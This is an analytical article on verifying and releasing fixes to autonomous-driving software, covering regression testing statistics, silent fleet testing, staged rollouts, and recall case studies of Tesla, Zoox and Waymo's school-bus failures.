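*Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the same trade-off in camera-based models. Its method, R2SE, selects the hardest 1% of training cases and trains adapters on them with reinforcement learning. On the road, the model would use these adapters only when an uncertainty estimate suggests a hard case, and would otherwise drive as before.

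On NAVSIM, R2SE forgot 41% fewer cases than reinforcement learning without protection against forgetting, and handled hard cases 48.7% better. Another method, which penalises changes to parameters that matter for earlier skills, protected general driving well but left the largest share of hard cases unsolved, so protection can also block the repair. However, NAVSIM hardly penalises a missed turn, so these results are weak evidence about junctions.

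Results by skill in the CARLA simulator are more useful here because an average can hide a skill that got worse. R2SE raised the average success rate over five skills from 64.4% to 67.8%. Emergency braking improved from 83% to 90% and giving way from 40% to 50%, but merging fell from 59% to 53%.

More training can also harm a model's driving or perception. *MindDrive* (2025) reports that its model drove best after two rounds of online reinforcement learning. With further rounds, its success rate fell from 55% to 45%, which the paper attributes to forgetting. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) uses 900,000 questions about unusual driving scenes to test vision-language models, and describes how one of them, RecogDrive, began to overlook obstacles after training on driving data.

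### Counting what each version gained and lost

The average pass rate can stay level while many individual results change. A single PlanTF update changed the pass or fail result in 26–29% of the scenarios outside the group it was training on. Over all 12 PlanTF runs, the planner lost 116 passes and gained 117 between learning a group and the end of training. A release test should list the scenarios the planner no longer passes, since one of them may be a left turn across traffic.

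Some of these changes are noise. Two PlanTF versions trained by the same method with different random seeds gave different results on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenarios. If an update makes no real difference, each change is as likely to be a loss as a gain, so two changes will go the same way half the time. Chance becomes an unlikely explanation only once six changes all go the same way, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time. Before sending the new version back for more training, engineers should rerun each lost scenario several times and check whether it is also lost after a second training run.

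Open-loop scores are a poor release test for the same planners. In 6 of the 12 PlanTF runs, the final version's plans were closer to the human path than before, but it did worse on every closed-loop measure, so a rule that approved any version with a smaller open-loop error would have released all six. Open-loop error is still useful as an early warning because it did reveal the complete collapses.

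It also helps to keep one kind of driving out of all the updates and test the model on it after each one. Li and colleagues did this with a high-speed group. With replay, Diffusion Planner's average position error rose from 3.0 to 3.8 metres on the seven groups used in the updates, but from 4.7 to 7.9 metres on the high-speed group. More than half of the high-speed rise had appeared after the first update, and the switch to unaveraged parameters may account for part of it.

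### Running silently in the fleet

No set of test scenarios covers every situation customers encounter. In a silent test, the car's computer runs the new version in the background while a human or the released version drives. The computer records the new version's plans without carrying them out and saves a clip when they differ sharply from what the car did. If 10,000 cars each make ten left turns a day, engineers get 100,000 comparisons daily without exposing anybody to the new version's mistakes.

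A silent test is a very large open-loop test, so it detects some failures better than others. Pulling away on red is easy to detect because the new version plans to go while the driver keeps the car at the line. Choosing the wrong lane is also visible if the log includes the route. Running wide is much harder to see because the driver keeps returning the car to a good position. In AlpaSim, Gao and colleagues found that the model made far fewer bad plans from such positions than when it drove the car itself.

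Someone also has to interpret every difference between the silent version's plan and what the human driver did, because the human may have been wrong. Running the new version silently can show that it would have turned into a short gap, but not how an oncoming driver would have reacted.

### How many clean passes are enough

At junctions, serious failures may be too rare for ordinary test drives to measure. Suppose the old version fails once in 2,000 passes through junctions that meet the written condition. If the fix does nothing, the chance of n passes without a failure is

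(1 − 1/2,000)ⁿ

If the failure rate were 1 in 2,000, the chance of seeing no failures in about 6,000 passes would be 5%. After 6,000 passes without a failure, an engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is now below 1 in 2,000, but not how far below.

*Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) balances two risks in choosing such a test. The consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a bad version, and the producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a good one. A test that allows no failures rejects many good versions. Allowing two failures in 12,600 passes rejects far fewer of them while keeping the consumer's risk at 5%.

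| True failure rate of the new version | Chance of passing: no failures in 6,000 | Chance of passing: at most two in 12,600 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 (no change) | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 22% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 55% | 87% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 74% | 97% |

Engineers have to choose the rule before the test, because the 5% no longer holds if they keep driving until the result looks good. They can also take earlier evidence into account. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) calculates how many miles a car must drive to support a claimed failure rate after a given number of failures, starting from how confident the engineers already were. Failure-free simulation can raise that initial confidence, provided the simulator can reproduce the failure.

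Both rules require a known failure rate for the old software, which is rarely available. If the 1 in 2,000 estimate comes from 10 failures in 20,000 passes, the true rate could plausibly be from 1 in 1,100 to 1 in 4,200. At 1 in 4,200, unchanged software would have a 24% chance of driving 6,000 passes without a failure.

### Detecting a halved failure rate

The safer approach is to measure both versions, but it takes much more driving. For failure rates p₁ before the fix and p₂ after it, the number of passes needed per version is approximately

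n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² / [2(√p₁ − √p₂)²]

The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the rate has not changed, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting a real change. For a drop from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 4,000, n is a little under 92,000 passes per version. Over that many passes, the old version should fail about 46 times and the new one about 23 times. Detecting a tenfold improvement takes only about 17,000 passes per version.

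Twenty test cars that each make 50 such passes a day would need three months to test each version. Simulating two sets of 92,000 drives of 20 seconds each would take about five weeks on eight processors, at the speed Da Col and colleagues measured for AlpaSim. This would measure the failure rate in simulation, which may differ from the rate on the road.

Engineers need much less test driving if they test where the failure is common. In the earlier example, cars failed 0.3% of left turns from lanes with worn arrows. To detect a fix that halves that rate, engineers need about 15,000 of these turns with each version. In simulation, they can also start both versions from identical situations, so differences in starting conditions don't affect the comparison.

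Small benchmarks can't reliably detect small changes either. With 56 scenarios, Li and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting a change only if it was at least about 0.14 to 0.17 on their scale from 0 to 1. Detecting an improvement of 0.05 would take 440 to 630 scenarios. A small test may show no measurable change even when the fix has caused a regression that matters.

### Why repeated junctions count for less

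All these figures hold only if the passes are independent, meaning the result of one pass doesn't change the chance of failure on the next. Repeated passes through the same junction aren't independent, because the layout, signals, map and paint stay the same.

Suppose the average rate of 1 failure in 2,000 passes comes entirely from one junction in twenty, where cars fail on 1% of passes. If a team drives 600 passes at each of ten junctions, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten is a bad one. Unchanged software would therefore have a 60% chance of completing all 6,000 passes without a failure, compared with 5% if passes were independent. If the team instead drives ten passes at each of 600 junctions, the chance is about 6%, so the formula for independent passes is again a good approximation.

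A test report should therefore state the number of junctions as well as the number of passes. Engineers should calculate uncertainty by treating all passes through a junction as one unit, much as Gao and colleagues did with their scenes. Driving both versions through the same junctions makes the comparison fairer, but the result still applies mainly to those junctions.

Tesla's European filing reports more than 230,000 tests on fixed routes in six cities, with no safety-critical events. If the tests were independent, the rate of such events would be below about 1 in 77,000 tests, with 95% confidence. But a fixed route passes the same traffic lights and roundabouts each time, so the tests are good evidence about those places and much weaker evidence about junctions in other cities.

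### A reviewer's turns in versions 14.3.6 and 14.3.7

There is usually much less public evidence about a fix than this. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v14.3.6 review* (July 2026) called that version of FSD a regression. At least three times, the car had turned onto a multi-lane road and driven over a dashed line while the steering wheel jerked back and forth, though it always ended up in the correct lane. The reviewer also found that the car no longer braked suddenly for birds, and warned that other owners' experiences might differ.

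A week later, Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v14.3.7 early review* (2026) reported, after about 90 miles of driving, that the hesitation and jerking were gone. The review doesn't say how many multi-lane turns those miles included. Suppose there were 30. If version 14.3.6 hesitated at one in ten such turns, the chance of 30 smooth turns without a fix would be 4%. If it hesitated at one in thirty, the chance would be 36%. The reviewer also knew which version was driving, and had predicted in the first article that the next version would solve the problem.

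The two reviews are good evidence that version 14.3.6 sometimes turned hesitantly, because three clear cases are enough to show that it happened. They are weak evidence that Tesla fixed the hesitation, and they can't show whether repairing the bird problem caused it, though forgetting could produce that kind of side effect.

### Tesla's 25-fold claim for version 15

Tesla, by contrast, has more than enough driving data to measure a change, but it hasn't published what it measured for version 15, which it released to a first group of customers in November 2026. In the release notes, as reprinted by Teslarati, it credits a new vision encoder with "improving the critical intervention rate by 25x". In its announcement, it instead promises 25 times better handling of "safety critical cases", which could mean something else, such as results on a collection of difficult clips.

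Phil Duan, a leader of Tesla's self-driving work, wrote on X that version 15 is 25 times safer than version 14. Nedelea points out in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that Tesla gives no baseline. Version 14 went through many releases, and the reviewer found two of them a week apart noticeably different. According to Faisal (2026), in *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim*, Electrek estimates that the improvement would mean roughly 50,000 miles between critical interventions. That implies about 2,000 miles for version 14.

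If Tesla compared similar drivers on similar roads, a 25-fold difference would be far too large to be noise. But interventions also depend on the driver. According to the same release notes, Tesla made its monitoring of driver attention less strict in the faster driving profiles, and a less attentive driver may intervene less often. Tesla also changed many other things in version 15, so crediting the encoder would require a control that runs version 15 with the old encoder.

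Even a correct figure would not show that turns had improved. Suppose version 14 needed 100 critical interventions in 200,000 miles, two of them because the car turned into oncoming lanes. If version 15 needs four over the same distance, all because of turns into oncoming lanes, the overall rate has improved 25-fold but those turns have become twice as common.

Independent data could eventually test part of the claim. Tesla's wide release was due in December, and no independent measurement of version 15 appears to have come out by late November. The most likely source is the FSD Community Tracker, which collects owners' reports of disengagements. Electrek noted that the tracker had about 40,000 miles of data for an earlier version, 13.2.9. Over that distance, there would be about 20 critical interventions at the old rate, about two after a tenfold improvement and about one after a 25-fold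 improvement. That much data could confirm a large improvement but couldn't show whether it was tenfold or 25-fold.

Crowd-sourced data on Tesla's Full Self-Driving should also be read with caution. *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, on Dominik Roth's blog, reports that the miles between critical disengagements appeared to rise 20-fold with version 14.1, then fell almost to version 13's level with version 14.2. Such swings may reflect who reports and where they drive as much as the software. Fortune (2025) reports that in January 2025 Elon Musk praised a rise in crowd-sourced figures from 85 to 724 miles per critical intervention as exponential improvement, but those were highway miles, which include few turns.

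Unlike Tesla, the tracker defines its terms. Running a red light or driving on the wrong side of the road counts as critical, but being in the wrong lane doesn't, so if version 15 became worse at choosing a lane before a junction, the tracker's headline figure would hardly change.

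## Releasing the fix and checking that it held

Some junction failures are so rare that no affordable test can measure them before release. For these failures, engineers learn whether a fix works only once the new version is carrying passengers or driving customers' cars. How the company releases that version determines how soon they find out and how many cars a bad fix affects.

### Staged release, hotfixes and rollback

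In a staged release, the company installs the new version on a small share of its cars, watches them, and then adds more. While both versions are on the road, engineers can compare them in the same cities, weather and traffic.

A small first stage catches common failures but can easily miss rare ones. Suppose a fleet meets 4,000 stopped school buses a week and the new software wrongly passes one in 400. If 5% of the cars have the new software, they will wrongly pass a bus about once every two weeks, and there is a 61% chance that they won't do so in the first week. Once every car has it, there will be about ten such failures a week. A stage should therefore last until its cars have met enough stopped school buses, not for a set number of days, because waiting longer in July, when schools are closed, would not help.

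A hotfix is a change that a company releases outside its normal schedule because the fault is urgent. Ideally it contains little besides the fix, so engineers can tell what caused any difference in behaviour. Releasing it quickly leaves less time for testing, especially of other manoeuvres.

Rollback, or returning to the previous version, is the quickest remedy when a fault arrived with the latest release, because engineers don't need to understand the fault and already know how the old version drives. But rollback also brings back every fault that the new version had repaired, and the old version may not work with newer maps or hardware. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo about school buses, NHTSA asks whether each modified component is interchangeable with earlier versions. In an end-to-end model, components often aren't interchangeable. Engineers can't move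 the old version's left-turn behavior into the new network, so they have to keep the whole new version or give it up.

A robotaxi operator can update or roll back its whole fleet within days. Customers have to install updates on their own cars, so several versions are on the road at once, and a complaint that arrives in December may be about October's software.

### When a software change becomes a recall

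Under US law, a software change is part of a recall if it corrects a safety defect. A safety defect is one that poses an unreasonable risk of accidents or of injury in an accident. The change counts as part of a recall even if no car has to visit a workshop and nobody has been hurt. Zoox and Waymo both filed recalls in December 2025 for behaviour that had caused no collisions. A manufacturer that decides its cars have a safety defect must report it to NHTSA and fix it free of charge. NHTSA can also investigate and, if necessary, order a recall.

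An update that makes turns smoother is therefore not a recall, while one that keeps the car out of oncoming traffic probably is. Many changes to driving software fall between the two, and the manufacturer is the first to judge them. Companies usually call their recalls "voluntary", which means only that they filed without an order, often after NHTSA had been asking questions for weeks.

The recall can come before or after the fix. Waymo decided to issue its school bus recall 15 days after the last car had received the new software. Waymo's Safety Board decided on the 2026 recall over freeway construction zones (NHTSA 26E035) on 8 June, eight days before the first cars received the update. For the recall over flooded roads, NHTSA accepted a report without a final remedy and told Waymo to describe the remedy in an amended report.

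Recall reports are useful even when the cars already have the fix, because the public learns from them what went wrong, in which versions and on which dates. The company also commits in them to a stated remedy, which NHTSA can later compare with what the cars do. According to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, Waymo favours further discussion of how recall procedures should apply to self-driving software that companies can keep updating. Waymo has a point, since it owns every affected car and has no customers to notify.

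### The rules in the EU and the UK

American manufacturers certify their own cars, whereas in the EU an authority has to approve a type of car before the manufacturer can sell it. UN Regulation No. 156, which applies to new cars in the EU, requires manufacturers to have a certified process for software updates. Before each update, they must check whether it affects anything the approval covers, and if it does, the authority has to assess the change before the cars receive it. A European authority can therefore examine a change to the way a car turns left before customers get it, while NHTSA usually examines it afterwards. The regulation also requires a car to return to its previous software, or to a safe state, if an update fails to install, but this doesn't help if an update installs properly and makes the car drive badly. If cars already on the road present a serious risk, the manufacturer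 must correct them and inform the authority immediately.

Britain also has type approval, and its manufacturers report safety defects to the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency. For self-driving cars, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company responsible for how its authorised vehicles drive, and lets the government vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation if those vehicles no longer meet the requirements. In 2025 the government planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, with pilot services before that.

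Requiring approval before release gives the authority a chance to stop a bad update, but it can also delay a good one. Whether or not approval is required, someone has to measure how the cars behave after the update.

### Tesla's 2023 recall and the reports of 2025

Tesla's recall of February 2023 shows how little a recall report may say about a fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) covers 362,758 cars with the software then called FSD Beta. It names four situations in which the car might break traffic laws before some drivers intervened:

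- driving through or turning at certain junctions on a "stale" yellow light, one that has been yellow for a while
- stopping too briefly at certain stop signs, particularly when nobody else is there
- adjusting its speed in certain zones where the limit varies
- leaving certain turn-only lanes to continue straight on

NHTSA had raised these concerns on 25 January and asked Tesla to file a recall. Tesla decided to recall the software on 7 February, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". It had found 18 warranty claims that might be related, and knew of no injuries. NHTSA described the problem more bluntly in its public notice than Tesla did in its report, writing that the software could make the car "act unsafe around intersections" (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

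Tesla's 2023 recall report leaves the cause blank. The remedy was an over-the-air update that Tesla expected to release in the coming weeks to "improve how FSD Beta negotiates certain driving maneuvers". The report includes no failure rate or test result, so nobody outside Tesla could have used it to check whether the update worked.

When NHTSA opened PE25012 in October 2025, owners and crash reports again described one of the four failures from 2023, cars driving straight on from turn-only lanes. The 2025 reports also described cars entering junctions on red, which is related to entering on a late yellow but more dangerous, and cars driving into opposing lanes, which was not on the 2023 list. Short stops at stop signs and poor adjustment to speed limits were not among the three main groups of 2025.

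This doesn't prove that the 2023 remedy failed, because Tesla replaced much of the software in between. In version 12, which reached customers in early 2024, Tesla replaced largely hand-written code for city driving with an end-to-end network. The 2023 update may have worked well until the code it corrected was replaced. The number of cars that could produce a report had also grown nearly eightfold, from 362,758 to 2,882,566.

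The return of the turn-only failure shows that a fix lasts only as long as the software that contains it. The company can keep the test for the failure and run it on every new version, because a scene in which the car approaches in a left-turn-only lane is as useful for testing a neural network as for testing hand-written code. Tesla may well have done this. If so, either the network passed the tests and failed at other junctions, or Tesla released it with a failure rate it considered acceptable.

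### Zoox's 62 lane crossings

Zoox disclosed more about its failure, but not enough to show whether the fix held. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025), a Zoox robotaxi made a wide right turn on 26 August 2025, partly entered the opposing lane and stopped for a time in front of oncoming traffic. Zoox then searched its field data for similar events and by 5 December had found 62 cases in which a car crossed a lane line unnecessarily at or near a junction. The recall covered 332 vehicles, including test vehicles with a driver on board.

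Zoox names three causes, which call for different repairs.

| Cause given by Zoox | Part of the system that probably needs work |
|---|---|
| Mislabelled double-parked vehicles | Perception, or the rules for deciding that a vehicle is parked |
| Unexpected routing changes | Navigation, or the way the planner responds to a late change |
| Poorly executed attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic | Planning inside the junction |

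From outside, the events all looked the same, with a car on the wrong side of the line. If Zoox had treated the wide turn of 26 August as a steering problem and retrained the path of right turns, it might have left most of the other cases unfixed. By collecting similar events before choosing a fix, it found causes that a single event could not have revealed. This took time, however, and the cars kept driving with the fault for more than two months before they received any update. The recall report mentions no restriction on them during that period.

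Zoox released the first update on 7 November, but it addressed only "a portion of the observed events". Between 8 and 18 December, Zoox developed and verified a second update to address additional causes. Its Safety Committee decided on the recall on 16 December, and three days later every Zoox vehicle in use on public roads had the new software.

The report doesn't give the number of lane-line crossings per junction before or after the updates, or show how many of the 62 cases came before and after 7 November. If the first update had changed nothing and the cars had driven equally far each week, about 17 of the 62 would have fallen in the four weeks after it. A count of three in those weeks would have been good evidence of an improvement, while a count of 20 would have suggested that there was none.

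Road driving could have done little to verify the second update. At the average rate for those months, the whole fleet would have made about six crossings in ten days, and probably fewer after the first update. Zoox must have relied mostly on simulation, recorded events or staged tests. These may have been good, but the report doesn't describe them.

Zoox says it considers the recall complete because all its vehicles have the update. That is a reasonable measure for a recall of brake hoses, since a car with a sound new hose no longer has the defect. After new driving software is installed on every car, engineers still have to find out whether the behaviour has stopped.

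### How a new prediction method sent cars past school buses

Waymo's school bus failure is the best documented of the three. In most of the US, drivers in both directions on an undivided road must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, a folding stop sign on its side. They must wait until the lights go off and the arm folds back. Some of Waymo's cars slowed or stopped, then drove on too early. This is the same kind of failure as pulling away while a traffic light is still red, but it can happen anywhere along a road.

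In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that its software had long included a feature that moves the car when the software detects that it is blocking a priority vehicle, including a public bus or school bus. This is sensible when a city bus is trying to pull out.

On 20 August 2025, Waymo released a version that changed how its software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as impeding the bus or another priority vehicle. The old feature then moved the car out of the way, as designed, which took it past the extended stop arm.

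Neither part was obviously broken. The feature had caused no such trouble before, and the new prediction method may have been more accurate on average. A test of predictions alone would not have revealed the failure, because the harm came from how another part of the software used them. A change to one component therefore requires closed-loop tests of manoeuvres that nobody meant to change. The timing may also have made the failure harder for Waymo to find, since any road tests over the summer would have met few school buses.

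The new version was on most of the fleet by mid-September. On 22 September, Waymo's field monitoring picked up a car that slowed to 5 mph and then drove on, which Waymo later identified as the first known case. In October, its engineers found the cause while analysing a rise in how often cars passed stopped school buses. Its Field Safety Committee approved a hotfix on 30 October, and Waymo installed it in stages from 5 to 17 November. On 2 December, its Safety Board decided to recall 3,067 vehicles.

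With the hotfix, the car no longer prioritizes moving out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus with active signals. This is better than only correcting the predictions, because it also protects against wrong predictions that nobody has seen yet. The fix still depends on the car detecting that the signals are active.

Rolling back to the previous version might have been faster, since the behaviour appeared only with the August release and the earlier version should not have had it. But by late October the fleet had been running the new version for weeks, and going back would have removed all its other improvements. The recall report doesn't say whether Waymo considered a rollback.

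Rollback would not have stopped every violation either, because some happened before the August release reached most cars. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations since May 2025. The Austin school district's count went back to the first week of classes in August. Waymo also described an "increased" rate, which implies that some cars had passed school buses before the release.

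One of these other cases may have first drawn NHTSA's attention. In Atlanta in September, a Waymo car came out of a driveway and drove around the front of a school bus while students were getting off. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports Waymo's explanation that the bus was blocking the driveway and that its lights and stop sign weren't visible to the car. That is a problem of perception, or of what a car should assume about a bus it sees from the side. When NHTSA opened its investigation, it said that earlier incidents of this kind were likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

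### Violations before and after full deployment

Austin was unusually well equipped to find these incidents because its school district had fitted cameras to all 519 of its school buses in 2024. The district's bus drivers had not reported any Waymo cars, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district found the violations only when the Atlanta case prompted it to review its video.

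Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November about software updates meant to resolve the problem. On 20 November the district replied that it had recorded five more violations since that letter. The district's lawyer wrote that "Waymo's software updates are clearly not working as intended" (quoted in Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*).

The five violations are weaker evidence than they seem because the installation only began on 5 November, and some cars in Austin may still have been running the old software until 17 November. Judging the fix would require the software version of each car involved. Without that, the safest method is to count only events after 17 November.

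| Events | When | Software | Cause made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 citations that Waymo links to the fault | 25 September–14 November | Old version, or installation under way | Car judged that it was impeding a priority vehicle |
| Five violations in the district's letter | 5–20 November | Mostly while installation was under way | None |
| Violations on bus cameras in December | December | Updated | None |
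| Violation on East Oltorf Street | 12 January 2026 | Updated | Remote assistant gave a wrong answer |
| Violation on a special-needs bus route | 14 January 2026 | Updated | None |

Some of the five violations in the letter may also be among the 12 citations. In the later rows, WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025) describes a December video in which a car drove past the bus's stop signal and only then stopped briefly. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that by late January Waymo had received at least four violations since the update.

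The district had documented 19 violations by 20 November, after about 13 weeks of school, and 24 by mid-January, after about five more. At the earlier rate, those five weeks would have brought about seven violations instead of five. With numbers this small, that is no clear change. The true rate could have fallen by 70% or not at all, and the number of Waymo cars in Austin may also have changed. Waymo says it has seen "material improvement" since the update. The public counts neither confirm nor contradict this, but they do show that the problem had not gone away.

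In early December, between the hotfix and the January violations, Waymo tested two of its cars with Austin's school buses. The district provided a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers for four hours. Waymo said it wanted to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions". Light patterns matter for recognising that a bus is loading, but they have little to do with a car's tendency to move out of the way, so Waymo may already have suspected a second cause. Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's head of transportation, told Ekbatani that two or three more violations followed the test.

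A parking lot is a reasonable place to record how different lights look to the cameras, but it can't reproduce a bus across five lanes of morning traffic, with other cars driving between the bus and the robotaxi.

### The remote assistant's wrong answer

This is roughly what happened on 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends improvements, reconstructed the event in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

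Shortly before 8 a.m., a school bus stopped to pick up students on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through lanes in each direction and a turning lane. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car approached from the opposite direction in clear daylight and was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus on its own side of the road.

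The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, the staff who advise the cars from a distance. While it waited, another vehicle passed the bus. Then an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the extended stop arms, followed by the car behind it. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none hit anyone.

This failure had a different cause from the one Waymo fixed in November, and the hotfix could not have prevented it. A rule that keeps the car stopped while the bus's signals are active has no effect once a person has told the car that they are inactive. To a bystander the two failures look the same, because in both the car stops for the bus and then leaves too early.

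The NTSB has not yet explained why the assistant answered "No". The image may have been unclear, the question may have been badly worded for a quick reply, or the assistant may have made a mistake. Each possibility suggests a different repair, and none involves retraining the driving model. In its letter to Waymo a month before this incident, NHTSA had asked what role remote assistance plays around school buses and how Waymo designs the screen its assistants use.

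Even careful assistants would make some mistakes. Suppose the fleet meets 2,000 stopped school buses a week and requests help with one in twenty. If assistants wrongly answer "No" in 1% of these cases, one car a week will drive past a bus it should have waited for. That mistake may send the car towards a child, whereas a wrong "Yes" only makes it wait another minute. It would be safer to require a second opinion before the car leaves, or to keep it standing until its own cameras show that the bus has withdrawn the stop arm.

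### Waymo's safety argument and the district's objection

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in a statement to CBS News that the company was confident its cars were "superior to human drivers" around school buses. He said the cars safely pass through "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" and that none of the incidents involved a collision. He also pointed out that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 school bus violations a year. Waymo's Safety Board had considered how often people illegally pass school buses when it decided on the recall.

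The published figures don't show whether Waymo's cars did better than the average driver, though the comparison is fair in principle. The district now records a little over 7,000 violations a year, or about 3,500 in half a school year. Waymo's 24 are roughly 0.7% of that, so its cars did better than average only if they made up more than 0.7% of the vehicles that met a stopped school bus in Austin. Waymo has said only that there are thousands of encounters a week across the country. NHTSA asked it how many times each car had met a stopped school bus, which is the figure needed for the comparison.

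FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* quotes another figure from Waymo, that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. This figure is more relevant to the children's overall safety, but it covers all driving, so it could hide a weakness around school buses, just as a fleet average can hide one bad junction.

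The district objects that children should not have to bear the risk while Waymo works on its software. Its letter describes a Waymo car driving past a stopped bus while a student who had just walked in front of the car was still in the road, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). The district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. On 24 November, NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had stopped or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused the district's request. When it announced the recall, it said it believed the recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.

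The disagreement is partly about what the stop arm is for. The law makes everyone stop because a bus hides children who are about to step out from in front of it. Waymo notes in its recall report that its cars' sensors could still detect people as the cars drove past a bus. Passing slowly may be illegal without being very dangerous if the car can see every child, but sensors can't see through a bus. A crash in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 shows the limits of a fast reaction, although no school bus seems to have been involved. A child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. By Waymo's account, its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, but it still hit her and caused minor injuries.

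Hafezizadeh credits the fall in human violations to fewer repeat offenders, so fines seem to change how people drive. But a fine doesn't change how Waymo's cars drive until engineers change the software, and until then any car in the fleet may repeat the error. Once a fix succeeds, every car improves together.

The hours the district asked for cover about a third of the day, including both rush hours, so Waymo would have given up a lot of service to prevent roughly one violation a week. A narrower restriction might have served both sides, because the district knows where and when its buses stop, and Waymo could have kept its cars off those streets at those times.

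### What the federal agencies have found

Neither agency has reached a conclusion. The NTSB's report on the January incident is preliminary, and the full investigation was expected to take 12 to 14 months, ending in early 2027. Lung and Carlson (2026) point out in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that the NTSB's recommendations will not be binding, although companies usually adopt them.

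NHTSA closed its first investigation in November 2026 and replaced it with a recall query, which examines whether a remedy was adequate and can lead to a new or wider recall. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said every car had the fix, and that the agency will investigate their causes. The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

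Whether "most" means that the fix failed depends on the period that NHTSA counted. About nine school weeks passed between the wide deployment of the faulty version and the end of the hotfix's installation. If the agency counted incidents up to November 2026, its count included about 35 school weeks after the fix. Even if the fix had halved the weekly rate, nearly twice as many incidents would have happened after it as before. If the count ended in early 2026, however, a majority after the fix would mean that the rate had hardly fallen or had risen.

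The outcome of the query may also depend on how the failure is defined. Waymo's recall describes a single cause, the software's determination that the car was impeding another vehicle. NHTSA's letter defines the failure by what the car does, which includes passing a school bus at any time while the bus's stop arm is out. By Waymo's definition, the hotfix may have worked perfectly and the January incident was a separate problem, but by NHTSA's the same failure continued. Engineers need a definition like Waymo's to repair a fault, but the broader one is better for checking the result because it also counts failures whose causes nobody has found yet.

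Waymo says that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. Some violations may have gone uncited, because a citation requires a camera or a police officer, and the first event in the recall report led to no citation. But Austin had cameras on every bus, so at one violation a week, the district would have recorded about 20 since March. If the district is still reviewing its video and Waymo's cars still drive there as much as before, the absence of citations is good evidence of improvement. Later changes would probably account for most of that improvement, since the November hotfix was already on every car when the January violations happened.
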